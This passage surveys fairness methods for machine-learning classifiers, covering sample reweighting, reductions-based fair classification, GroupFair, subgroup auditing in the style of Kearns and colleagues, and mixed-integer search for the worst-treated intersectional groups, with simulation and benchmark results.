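Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, used simulations to find out who gains and loses from Kamiran and Calders' weights. They created two non-overlapping groups, A and B. Ten per cent of group B had the condition to be predicted, as did about 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A. Group A made up either a fifth or half of the population. For each of the six combinations, they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people, using 70% of each for training and the rest for testing. The labels were accurate, and the three features besides group membership were unrelated to it.

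The weights made almost no difference when the groups had equal prevalence, but they roughly halved the gap in positive predictions when prevalence differed. They also shrank the gap in false negative rates, the share of true cases that the model misses. For example, this gap fell from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1 when group A had the higher prevalence. But part of the improvement came from missing more cases in the higher-prevalence group. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

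| Size of higher-prevalence group | Prevalence, compared with other group | Rise in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority (20%) | 13.5% vs 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| Half | 13.5% vs 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| Half | 10% vs 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| Majority (80%) | 10% vs 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

The minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. This rise accounted for 74% of the narrowing of the gap, and better detection in the majority accounted for the other 26%.

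Small groups lose most because the weights pull each group towards the overall prevalence, which is close to the larger group's. In the first row of the table, overall prevalence is 10.7%. For the minority, the weights have the same effect as raising the threshold from 50% to about 57%.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a user who checked only accuracy would not notice. In a population of 10,000 with a minority of 2,000, the classifier would miss about 16 more cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority.

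The pattern held for all six classifiers that Ionescu and colleagues tried, including tree-based models and a neural network. The false negative rate of a higher-prevalence minority rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. With a decision tree, the two groups' rates were almost equal before weighting and 4.3 points apart afterwards.

These results depend on accurate labels. If doctors screen a group less often for postpartum depression, its recorded prevalence may be too low, and weights that raise its predicted risk may correct an error. Ionescu and colleagues did not test intersectional groups, though they suggest that small groups and extreme weights could increase the effects. They recommend checking each group's error rates before and after weighting. If the goal is equal error rates, they suggest considering methods that target those rates directly, such as separate thresholds.

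### Equalized odds and continuous attributes

In these simulations, the weights closed about four-fifths of the gap in false negative rates but only about half the gap in positive predictions, even though they are designed to remove the link between group and label. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) helps explain this by proving that a model trained with the weights satisfies equalized odds on its training data if, among people with the same label, the other features are unrelated to group membership.

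Under this condition, group membership adds no information about the weighted labels beyond what the features provide, so the trained model does not use it. Its predictions depend only on the features, which have the same distribution in every group once the label is fixed. This is a strong assumption. If it held, an unweighted model could satisfy equalized odds by leaving out group membership. The assumption fails if, for example, Black and white borrowers who repay tend to live in different neighbourhoods and the model uses their postcodes.

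Xi and Yu mainly aim to extend the weights to continuous attributes and outcomes, where a particular pair of values may occur only once. They replace the shares in the formula with densities, which they estimate either by counting nearby records or by smoothing with a kernel, a bell-shaped curve centred on each record. The same calculation can handle several attributes at once.

The test used a linear regression that predicts crime rates in the Communities data. The protected attributes were the percentages of Black, white and Asian residents. The fairness violation measures how much a community's predicted crime rate reveals about each percentage beyond what the true crime rate reveals. It is zero when the prediction reveals nothing more.

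| | No weights | Nearby records | Kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violation, Black residents | 0.201 | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Violation, white residents | 0.274 | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| Violation, Asian residents | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Variation explained (R²) | 0.635 | 0.529 | 0.493 |

The weights greatly reduced the two large violations but also considerably lowered predictive power. Xi and Yu measured each percentage separately, so the results do not show how communities with particular combinations fared. Density estimates also rely on similar values being close together, which makes sense for ages and percentages but not for categories such as religion.

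### Searching for better weights

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses the trained model's results to choose the weights. Its genetic algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight per combination of cell and label. It trains a random forest with each set and scores the forest on predictive performance and fairness. It then mixes and slightly alters the better sets to make new ones, and repeats this for 50 generations, or about 1,000 evaluations. The user gets a range of models with different trade-offs between performance and fairness.

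Saini and colleagues compared these evolved weights with weights from Kamiran and Calders' formula and with equal weights on 11 datasets. The evolved weights gave significantly better trade-offs than both alternatives on ten datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when a size-weighted gap in false negative rates replaced demographic parity. The formula did not do significantly better than equal weights on either fairness measure.

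The comparison favours the search because a method scores better when it offers many different trade-offs. The formula produces one set of weights, and its 1,000 models differed only in their random starting points. Saini and colleagues also chose the best trade-offs using the test data, which favours a method with more varied models.

Reweighting can improve a parity score without making anyone better off. Saini and colleagues illustrate this with six people in two groups. Before reweighting, the model accepts three of the four people in one group and neither person in the other. Afterwards, it accepts one of the four and still nobody in the other group. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25, and accuracy stays at 67%.

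The nine public benchmark datasets have at most two protected attributes, so the search had to find at most eight weights. With ten binary attributes, it would have to find 2,048 and retrain the model for every set of weights it tried.

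## Updating the training weights in rounds

Saini and colleagues' genetic algorithm needs about 1,000 training runs because each run yields only overall scores for performance and fairness. But a model's predictions also show which groups it approves too rarely, and by how much. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses those gaps to choose the weights for the next round of training. The method is called a reduction because it turns fair classification into a series of ordinary weighted training problems.

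### From multipliers to weights

The same multipliers determine both the training weights and the thresholds of the optimal fair classifier. Under demographic parity, the loss from approving an applicant is c(x) if they repay and c(x) + 1 if they default, where c(x) is the sum of the adjustments for their groups. The loss from refusing is 1 if they would have repaid and 0 otherwise. Each training example is relabeled with the decision that has the lower loss and weighted by the difference between the two losses.

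Suppose again that women are half of applicants and have a multiplier of −0.04, while over-60s are a fifth and have a multiplier of −0.02. For an older woman, c is −0.12. If she repaid, the loss is −0.12 for approving her and 1 for refusing her, so her weight is the difference, 1.12. If she defaulted, the loss is 0.88 for approving her and 0 for refusing her, so her weight is 0.88.

| | c | Weight if repaid | Weight if defaulted |
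| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older women | −0.12 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Younger women | −0.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Older men | −0.04 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Younger men | +0.06 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

With these weights, the best decision is to approve when η × (1 − c) > (1 − η) × (1 + c), which simplifies to the earlier threshold rule, η > (1 + c)/2.

The two weights for each cell add up to 2, unlike Kamiran and Calders' weights, which were 3.0 and 0.78 for older women in the hiring example. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their method can produce those weights too, but only under equalized odds, which has a separate adjustment for each label. Kamiran and Calders designed them for demographic parity.

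For a small group, the correction can reverse the training labels. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, a multiplier of −0.02 gives c = −1.98. The penalty for approving a member who defaulted is then −0.98, which is lower than the penalty for refusing them. The example therefore gets a positive label and a weight of 0.98, so the model trains as if everyone in the group had repaid.

### What happens in each round

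Each group has two constraints, because its approval rate must be neither too far above the population's nor too far below it. Each constraint has its own multiplier, and the group's λ is the multiplier for the upper limit minus the one for the lower limit. The lender goes through these steps:

1. Give every constraint the same multiplier. The two multipliers for each group cancel out, so the first round is ordinary training.
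2. Convert the multipliers into weights and labels, and train a model.
3. Measure how far the model exceeds each limit or stays inside it.
4. Raise the multipliers of violated constraints relative to the others, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when further changes would gain little, and keep the models from all the rounds. For each new applicant, pick one of them at random and use its decision.

In step 4, the lender keeps a running total θ_k for each constraint k. After each round it adds s × (gap_k − α) to the total, where s is a step size and α is the tolerance. The new multiplier is

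λ_k = B × e^(θ_k)/(1 + Σ_j e^(θ_j)),

so the multipliers never add up to more than a chosen cap B.

Agarwal and colleagues analyse this as a game. One player picks a classifier to minimise the error plus the fairness penalties, and the other picks multipliers to maximise that sum. The players' choices, averaged over all rounds, approach an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching. The algorithm stops when neither could gain more than a small amount ν.

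The random mixture can be fair even if no single round's model is. For the earlier lender, the most accurate fair rule approves everyone with a good credit record and 40% of the women with poor ones. A model that minimises weighted error will normally approve all the women with poor records or none of them. As the multiplier for women hovers around −0.4, some rounds produce models that approve these women and others do not. If 40% of the models approve them, picking a model at random for each decision produces exact parity.

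Keeping every model takes memory. *FIFA* (2022) notes that this is less feasible for very large models and that users then prefer grid search, which tries a range of multipliers and keeps the single best classifier. With one binary attribute and demographic parity, grid search varies only one number, because the adjustments for the two groups must average to zero. With four groups it varies three numbers, or six under equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

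The tolerance applies to each group's gap from the population, so two groups can differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, warns of this for the grid-search version in the AIF360 toolkit.

### How many rounds, and how fair the result is

The theorems assume that the training routine always finds the best classifier for the current weights. If there are K constraints and no classifier can exceed a limit by more than ρ, then after T rounds

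ν ≤ B ln(K + 1)/(sT) + sρ²B.

With a suitable step size, the algorithm therefore reaches any chosen ν within 4ρ²B² ln(K + 1)/ν² rounds. For demographic parity and equalized odds, ρ is at most 2.

A second theorem covers new applicants. For most kinds of model, with high probability,

error ≤ lowest fair error + 2ν + Õ(1/√n),

gap for group g ≤ α + (1 + 2ν)/B + Õ(1/√n_g).

Here n is the number of training examples and n_g is the number from group g. The lowest fair error is the lowest error that any mixture of the available classifiers can achieve within the tolerance. Õ omits constants and logarithms, including a term for how flexible the model is. The middle term in the second line appears because the cap B limits how heavily the algorithm can penalise a violation.

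Suppose a lender sets B = 50 and ν = 0.01, so that the middle term is about 0.02. For the 20 single-attribute groups formed by ten binary attributes, the first theorem's limit is then 1.5 billion rounds, and no lender would train a model that many times. For all 59,049 gerrymandering groups, the limit is only about three times as high, because the number of constraints appears inside a logarithm. These are worst-case figures, but they make it plausible that reductions often stop before converging, as Xian and Zhao suspected.

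The fairness guarantee is weaker for small groups. According to the constants in the proof, sampling error in a group's rate can increase its gap by as much as about 6.7/√n_g, where n_g is the number of people in the group. This bound holds at 95% confidence for one group alone and doesn't account for the model's flexibility. It is 0.1 for a group of 4,500 people and 1.34 for a group of 25, which makes the guarantee meaningless for the smaller group because no gap can exceed 1. Under equalized odds, n_g counts only the group's members with a given label.

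Agarwal and colleagues also loosen the limits during training, because a chance gap in the sample could otherwise rule out the best fair classifier.

The fairness guarantee depends on measuring the model's predictions. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) also changes weights in rounds, but it constrains the weights themselves. Boosting trains a sequence of simple models, each with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. For equal opportunity, the method keeps the total weight on positive examples nearly equal between two groups. The paper calls this a "reweighting surrogate" and says it may encourage fairer models but does not formally guarantee them.

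### GroupFair and overlapping groups

Agarwal and colleagues developed their method for one protected attribute, which can combine several attributes. Yang and colleagues extended it to overlapping groups with an algorithm called GroupFair. Each example's cost includes an adjustment for every group the person belongs to, as in the table of weights for women and over-60s. If the groups do not overlap and there are two classes, GroupFair can reproduce the original reduction exactly.

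Its main theorem has the same form as the earlier one. Let V be the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the available classifiers can fit, and define

d(m) = √((V ln n + ln(1/δ))/m).

With probability at least 1 − δ, up to constants inside the O,

error ≤ lowest fair error + ν + O(d(n)),

violation ≤ (1 + ν)/B + ε + O(d(n_min)),

where n_min is the size of the smallest group and ε is the amount by which the lender loosens the limits during training. This ε must itself be at least of the order of d(n_min).

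The sampling term therefore depends heavily on the choice of groups. If a lender has 10,000 applicants and ten evenly split binary attributes, the term is more than 20 times as large for the cells that combine all ten attributes as for the single-attribute groups. Yang and colleagues think some dependence on the smallest group is unavoidable unless gaps are weighted by group size, because controlling a gap requires estimating it.

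GroupFair also handles more than two classes. An example can then count partly towards one class and partly towards another. If the three possible predictions for someone have penalties of 0, 1 and 1.2, the example gets a weight of 1.4, split 86% to the first class and 14% to the second. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) likewise extends the reduction to many classes, and its error bounds also depend on the number of examples from each group.

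### Replacing retraining with a formula

Retraining in every round is slow, so a second version of GroupFair trains just one model to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, η̂. Each round then only recalculates the thresholds and approves applicants whose η̂ is above (1 + c)/2. Yang and colleagues call this the plug-in version because it puts estimated probabilities into the formula for the optimal classifier. Like LinearPost, it is essentially a post-processing method, but it finds the multipliers by repeatedly measuring gaps instead of solving a linear programme.

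The two versions have different weaknesses. Retraining can do no better than the best mixture of models of the chosen type, such as linear classifiers. The plug-in version can approach the best of all possible classifiers, but only if its probabilities are right. With J constraints and T rounds, its guarantee is

violation ≤ 2J/√T + O(J × κ).

Besides sampling error, κ contains a term that grows with

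Δ × Σ_g 1/π_g,

where Δ is the average error in the estimated probabilities and π_g is group g's share of the population. Errors in the probabilities therefore weaken the guarantee more when there are many groups or when groups are small. For the lender with ten evenly split attributes, the sum of 1/π_g is 40 for the single-attribute groups and at least a million for the cells. The bound on classification error contains κ as well, multiplied by the cap B.

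### Retraining and plug-in compared

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on four datasets, with demographic parity across single-attribute groups. They varied the tolerance from 0.001 to 1 and set B to 50. The table gives the average training time in seconds for one tolerance. The times differ between the 2020 preprint and the NeurIPS conference version.

| | Records | Attributes | Retraining, preprint | Plug-in, preprint | Retraining, published | Plug-in, published |
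| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities | 1,994 | 12 | 684.4 | 11.5 | 107.0 | 11.0 |
| Adult | 2,020 | 7 | 424.0 | 8.5 | 212.9 | 10.5 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 3 | 187.0 | 4.4 | 16.5 | 6.3 |
| Law school | 1,823 | 3 | 68.6 | 3.8 | 13.4 | 8.8 |

The preprint reports that the plug-in version trains 50 times as fast on Adult and 18 times as fast on the law school data. In the published paper, these figures fall to 20 and 1.5. The plug-in version is faster in every case, but the published figures don't support the preprint's claim that it is almost two orders of magnitude faster.

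The time saved also depends on the number of groups. When Yang and colleagues constrained gerrymandering groups on Adult, retraining took 817 seconds and the plug-in version took 700. Seven binary attributes can form up to 2,187 such groups, so handling the groups probably took more time than training in both versions. Both were still faster than Kearns and colleagues' algorithm.

On single-attribute groups, both versions gave much better trade-offs than a linear model with a penalty on the squared gaps. However, the plug-in version exceeded its fairness limits more often on test data. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated probabilities may be the cause, since these errors appear in the theorem.

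That explanation is doubtful, because under demographic parity such errors should mainly reduce accuracy, as they do with LinearPost. Sampling noise is another possible cause. The datasets are small (the Adult sample is only about 4% of the full dataset), and the plug-in method, as the paper describes it, fits the probabilities on half the data and measures gaps on only the other half.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the original reduction on larger datasets: the full Adult data, COMPAS, Dutch and 20,649 law school records. They trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees, and compared the results with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing and Kamiran and Calders' methods. One experiment on Adult used the four groups formed by combining sex and race, with race coded as white or non-white.

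The reduction did at least as well as the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Kamiran and Calders' weights gave good accuracy for the disparity they left, but often left a substantial amount. Post-processing left no statistically detectable disparity but sometimes made more errors than the reduction at a similar level of fairness. Most methods greatly reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy, though errors rose more on the Dutch dataset. To make the comparison even, every classifier could use the protected attribute, although the reduction needs it only during training.

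### Weights from estimated group membership

The training-time algorithm by Yang, Huang and Chang first trains a model to estimate the probability of each combination of cell and label for each person. For a given set of multipliers, it uses these probabilities to calculate the person's optimal threshold t(x), then trains a classifier that weights false positives by t(x) and false negatives by 1 − t(x). For an older woman whose cell is known, these weights are 0.44 and 0.56, exactly half the weights of 0.88 and 1.12 in the reduction.

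The two methods differ when the classifier cannot use the protected attributes. The reduction still weights each training example by the person's recorded groups, so a woman and a man with identical features and labels get different weights. Yang, Huang and Chang give both the same weight, based on how likely someone with those features is to belong to each cell. With unlimited data and correct probabilities, both methods produce the same classifier. Estimated probabilities smooth out chance variation in who is in the sample, but errors in the group predictor carry over into the weights.

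Yang, Huang and Chang prove that, with the right multipliers, minimising these costs over all possible classifiers gives the optimal fair one. They set the multipliers by grid search, so the result is a single classifier instead of a random mixture. This version often beat their post-processing one, but its search takes much more computation because each combination of multipliers requires a new training run instead of only new thresholds.

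### Weights from each example's own loss

Xu and Dolatabadi (2025), in *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities*, change the weights continually within a single training run. They replace each example's loss ℓ, which measures how wrong the model is about it, with

(1 + ℓ)^(1 + β)/(1 + β).

In each training step, this has the same effect as multiplying the example's weight by (1 + ℓ)^β. With β = 2, an example with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 1.21, and one with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 9. Training is unchanged when β is zero, and the examples with the largest losses dominate as β grows.

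The user chooses a value of β for each of two groups and a fixed weight for each group's average loss. The algorithm takes a small random batch from each group, calculates an update from each, and combines the two updates using the fixed weights. Xu and Dolatabadi prove that this converges at a rate of 1/√T over T steps, the same as ordinary stochastic training. For neural networks, the theorem guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes no longer help. Neither result limits the gap between the groups, because the algorithm never measures it.

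They mainly aim for equal accuracy. They trained a logistic regression on Adult and compared people who have doctorates with everyone else, using the same β for both groups. The table shows the gaps between the two groups on test data.

| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.145 |
| Positive predictions | 0.285 | 0.315 | 0.345 |
| True positive rate | 0.104 | 0.131 | 0.160 |

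As β rises, the accuracy gap shrinks, but the gaps in positive predictions and true positive rates grow, so the model moves further from demographic parity and equal opportunity. A neural network showed the same pattern. This is probably because most people with doctorates in the Adult dataset earn over $50,000. Predicting a high income for more of them makes the model more accurate for that group but widens the other two gaps.

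The test set has only 181 people with doctorates. If all the improvement in the accuracy gap came from that group, it would amount to about five people. Xu and Dolatabadi tested only pairs of groups and left intersectional groups to future work.

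## Searching for the worst-treated subgroup when there are too many to list

Reductions and GroupFair keep multipliers for every group on a list. A computer can list the 59,049 gerrymandering groups that ten binary attributes form, but twelve attributes with several values each can form tens of millions. Kearns and colleagues replace the list with a search. One algorithm, the auditor, looks for the group with the largest violation, and another, the learner, retrains the classifier on reweighted data to reduce that violation.

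### Which groups the auditor searches

No imperfect classifier can be fair to every possible set of people, because it is unfair to the set it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule on the protected attributes can define, such as conjunctions ("women over 60") and linear groups. A linear rule adds up a person's attributes with chosen weights and includes everyone whose total exceeds a cutoff. If all the attributes are yes-or-no, every conjunction is also a linear group. Linear rules on 18 attributes can split 1,994 records in up to about 7 × 10^43 ways.

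The question of which combinations deserve protection has also come up in court. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, recount DeGraffenreid v General Motors, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge worried that protected classes would multiply.

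Kearns and colleagues focus on false positive rates, though their method also works for demographic parity. Their limit on each group g is

P(g, Y = 0) × |P(Ŷ = 1 | g, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)| ≤ α.

Because the first factor weights each gap by the group's size, the sampling error does not depend on the size of the smallest group. Apart from a term for the confidence level, the error is at most of the order of √((V + W) × (log n)/n), where V and W are the VC dimensions of the classifiers and of the groups. For linear rules, the VC dimension is the number of attributes plus one, however many groups the rules can form.

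### One round of the game

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers, half of whom defaulted. The models trained so far approve 20% of the defaulters, but only 5% of the 100 older women among them. The auditor takes these steps:

1. Give each defaulter a score equal to the overall false positive rate minus the share of models that approve that person. A defaulter whom every model refuses scores 0.2, and one whom every model approves scores −0.8. People who repaid score zero.
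2. Find the group with the highest total score. If the models all agree, the older women's total is 95 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.8 = 15. Dividing by 1,000 gives their weighted gap, 0.015.
3. Reverse the signs and search again, this time for groups that the models approve too often.
4. If the larger of the two gaps exceeds the tolerance, put the whole multiplier cap B on that group. Otherwise, set every multiplier to zero.

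The learner then responds to the average of the auditor's choices over all rounds. For someone who defaulted, the cost of approval is

1 + Σ_g λ_g × (P(g | Y = 0) − 1[x in g]),

where λ_g is positive for groups approved too rarely and negative for groups approved too often. Approving someone who repaid costs −1, and refusing anyone costs nothing. If B is 10 and the auditor has picked older women in one round out of ten, and no group in the others, their average multiplier is 1.

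| Cost of approving | Never picked | Picked once in ten rounds | Picked twice in ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone who repaid | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Older women who defaulted | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Other defaulters | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

As in the reduction, the size of each cost becomes the example's training weight, and a negative cost, like the one for older women in the last column, reverses the label. The new model then joins the random mixture. The lender has to store multipliers only for the groups the auditor has picked.

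### Why auditing is hard

The auditor's second step is the difficult one. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a well-known problem called weak agnostic learning. The task is to find a rule in a given class that predicts labels slightly better than a coin flip, whenever the class contains a rule that does so by a larger margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to fit the labels perfectly.

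The connection comes from treating the classifier's decisions as the labels. If a group's approval rate differs from everyone else's, membership helps to predict who gets approved. When the classifier approves half of all people, the rule "approved if and only if in the group" has an accuracy of

1/2 + 2 × (the group's weighted gap),

with the gap counted as positive if the group's approval rate is above average. In the fairness gerrymandering example, the weighted gap for Black men is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and guessing that only Black men get approved is right for 75% of people.

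For classifiers that approve half of all people, the theorem has two directions:

- Suppose an auditor finds a gap of at least γ/2 − ε whenever some group has a gap of γ/2. Then a learner can find a rule with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ/2 − ε whenever some rule reaches 1/2 + γ.
- Suppose a learner finds a rule with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ − ε whenever some rule reaches 1/2 + γ. Then an auditor can find a gap of at least (γ − ε)/2 whenever some group has a gap of γ.

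The same holds for false positive rates if the auditor looks only at people with a negative label. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can agnostically learn conjunctions or linear rules on every distribution of data, so none can audit the groups they define on every distribution either.

This result applies to the worst case, and real data may be easier. The equivalence holds separately for each distribution, so a learning method that works well on a particular dataset can also be effective for auditing on it. Logistic regression and boosting often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues use this to justify a fast regression as the auditor.

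Hsu and colleagues later studied whether well-behaved data makes the problem easy. They assume that the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution and that each group's boundary passes through the average person. Under these assumptions, their algorithm comes within any fixed margin of the worst violation in polynomial time, though the time can grow steeply as the margin shrinks. Every such group contains exactly half the population, so the result does not cover small intersections. If the boundary need not pass through the average, they show that even detecting whether a mistreated group exists is hard, assuming that Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography, is hard.

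*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to groups that are exactly half the population. Under the same kind of assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the worst violation, where d is the number of attributes and c is any positive constant. This is compatible with the earlier algorithm because that algorithm's margin stays fixed as d grows. Neither result is very informative for ten attributes, where the margin in the hardness result would be larger than any possible weighted gap.

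### The proved algorithm and the one used in experiments

Kearns and colleagues describe two ways to play the game. In the first, the learner adds random noise to its accumulated costs before each training run, a technique called Follow the Perturbed Leader. The auditor responds to a sample of the resulting models. If both players solve their own problems perfectly, this version provably comes within about ν of the lowest fair error and the tolerance after

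T = 4√n × ln(2/δ)/ν⁴

rounds, with probability 1 − δ. T is polynomial in n and 1/ν but enormous in practice. For 1,994 records, ν = 0.01 and 95% confidence, it is about 66 billion rounds, each with many training runs.

The experiments use the second version, fictitious play, in which each player plays the best response to the average of the other's past choices. This requires only one training run for the learner per round and no added noise, but the proof guarantees convergence only in the limit, not in a polynomial number of rounds.

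Setting the cap B to 10, as in the experiments, further weakens the theoretical guarantee. The bound then allows violations to exceed the tolerance by slightly more than 0.1, which is about four times the unconstrained model's violation on the main dataset. The evidence that fictitious play works is therefore empirical.

### What happens when the auditor misses a group

If the learner's training method is imperfect, the classifier may be less accurate than it could be. If the auditor misses a group, the learner never receives a penalty for mistreating it, and the final classifier looks fairer than it is. Any violation the auditor finds is only a lower bound on the largest one.

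The regression used in the experiments predicts each person's score from the protected attributes and puts everyone with a positive (or negative, depending on the sign convention) prediction in the group. This can fail on the gerrymandering example, where false positive rates are equal by sex and by race, so a linear regression on sex and race predicts a score of zero for everyone. It identifies no group, even though Black men have a weighted gap of 0.0625. Adding the product of sex and race as an input would reveal the pattern, but the number of products also grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Hsu and colleagues point out that these regression heuristics offer no guarantee, even in principle.

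### The game on real data

Kearns and colleagues first tested fictitious play on the Communities dataset, with linear groups defined by 18 protected attributes. The classifier had to identify the 30% of communities with the most violent crime, so always predicting "low crime" gives an error of 30%. Most runs largely settled after 6,000 rounds. The trade-offs ranged from an error of 12% with a violation of 0.025 to an error of 21% with no violation the auditor could find.

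The same team extended the tests to four datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). They use the term "rich subgroup fairness" for fairness over a very large structured class of groups.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Error of always guessing one label | Convergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities | 1,994 | 18 | 30% | Within thousands of rounds |
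| Law school | 2,053 | 4 | 49% | Within thousands of rounds |
| Student | 396 | 5 | 47% | Less clear |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | 50% | Not after about 180,000 rounds |

On Communities, the violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rose from 12% to 16%. For a group whose low-crime members make up 10% of all communities, this would correspond to a gap shrinking from 26 percentage points to less than 5. Even where the algorithm did not converge, users could choose among its many intermediate models, which offered a range of trade-offs.

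The follow-up study also tested whether enforcing fairness on single attributes was enough to make subgroups fair. Applying a version of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction to one attribute at a time left much larger subgroup violations than the game on three datasets, but did almost as well on the law school data. On the student data, the game eliminated the violation it could detect while raising error by 2 percentage points. The single-attribute method reduced the violation only to 0.002 and raised error by more than 3 points. In a few cases, the single-attribute method slightly beat the game on subgroup fairness, which Kearns and colleagues attribute to the imperfect heuristics in both methods.

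A brute-force search of 400 linear groups was also used to check the auditor on the Communities dataset, with only two protected attributes, the percentages of Black and white residents. At the start, 61% of the groups had a violation above 0.02, and the largest was 0.028. The bias reversed direction in the early rounds, but by round 1,301 every violation was below 0.0028. This is good evidence that the heuristic can work with two attributes. The main experiment can't be checked this way, because the same grid for its 18 attributes would have about 2.6 × 10^23 groups.

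Both studies measured error and fairness on the training data. The worst-case bound is too loose to tell us much about new data. For Communities, √((V + W) × (log n)/n) is about 0.7 before constants, while the measured violations are around 0.02. Kearns and colleagues expect actual generalisation to be much better than the bound, but neither study tested this.

### When listing is faster than searching

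Yang and colleagues compared this algorithm with the two versions of GroupFair on gerrymandering groups, weighting gaps by group size in all three. GroupFair lists every group present in the data before training. The three methods had roughly equal trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but their average training times in the preprint differed.

| | Kearns and colleagues | GroupFair, retraining | GroupFair, plug-in |
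| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 2,213.7 s | 817.0 s | 699.8 s |
| German credit | 821.5 s | 40.4 s | 13.0 s |
| Law school | 1,674.4 s | 49.4 s | 17.7 s |

Yang and colleagues describe GroupFair as one to two orders of magnitude faster, which is true for German credit (the two versions are 20 and 63 times as fast) and the law school data (34 and 95 times), but not for Adult (2.7 and 3.2 times).

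Adult's longer list of groups probably explains the difference. Adult has up to 2,187 groups, while German credit and law school, with three binary protected attributes each, have at most 27. Listing is therefore the better choice for a few attributes, but its advantage shrinks as the list grows. The preprint gives no gerrymandering times for Communities, whose 12 attributes could form up to 531,441 groups.

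### Exact search with mixed-integer optimisation

An auditor can also search a huge class of groups without listing them all or relying on regression. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses a linear programme in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each attribute value has an unknown that equals 1 if the group's definition includes it and 0 if not. Linear constraints ensure that a person belongs to the group exactly when they have every included value. The solver discards families of groups once it can show that none of them beats the best group found so far. If it runs to completion, it proves that no conjunction of attribute values has a larger violation than the group it returns.

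The paper also shows that the size-weighted gap for demographic parity equals

P(Ŷ = 1) × P(Ŷ = 0) × |P(g | Ŷ = 1) − P(g | Ŷ = 0)|.

The first two factors are the same for every group, so the worst group is the one whose share of the approved people differs most from its share of the refused people.

The experiments used Californian census records from 2018. The last column gives the average number of conjunctions the solver had to constrain when training a fair classifier.

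| Task | People | Protected attributes | Possible conjunctions | Constrained in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Travel time | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |
| Mobility | 80,329 | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 378,817 | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 |
| Public coverage | 138,554 | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 |

In the auditing test, the solver searched for the worst group in samples of 50,000 people, using the true labels as the decisions. Within the 10,000-second limit, it found the worst conjunction on every dataset and proved that it was the worst. It found the same groups when limited to ten minutes, but sometimes failed to when limited to five.

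Linear groups were harder because they need a whole-number variable for each person rather than for each attribute value. The solver did not finish within the limit, but it consistently found linear groups with notably larger violations than those found by GerryFair, the software implementation of Kearns and colleagues' algorithm. Some of these searches started from GerryFair's answer, so they could only match or improve on it. GerryFair's auditor still missed worse groups, so it could pass a classifier that violates the tolerance.

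Conjunctions are also easier to interpret. On the travel time data, the worst-treated conjunction was white women, while the corresponding linear group was defined by a weighted sum of 18 terms.

For training, the solver starts with no fairness constraints, finds a classifier and searches for a group that exceeds the tolerance. It adds a constraint for that group, solves again and repeats. No run needed more than 47 constraints. So few are enough partly because size weighting exempts most groups. With 12 attributes, each person belongs to at most 4,096 conjunctions, so at most 409,600 conjunctions can contain at least 1% of the people. At a tolerance of 0.01, more than 99% of the 56 million conjunctions are therefore too small to violate the limit.

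The linear classifiers were trained on 10,000 people and tested on another 10,000, with a time limit of four hours. The tolerance for violations was 0.01, or 0.005 for the mobility data. Accuracy was only modestly lower than that of an unconstrained classifier. Violations stayed almost exactly within the tolerance on the training data and were mostly below 1.5 times the tolerance on the test data. On the public coverage data, GerryFair was less accurate and exceeded the tolerance even in training, although its runs often took almost twice the allotted time.

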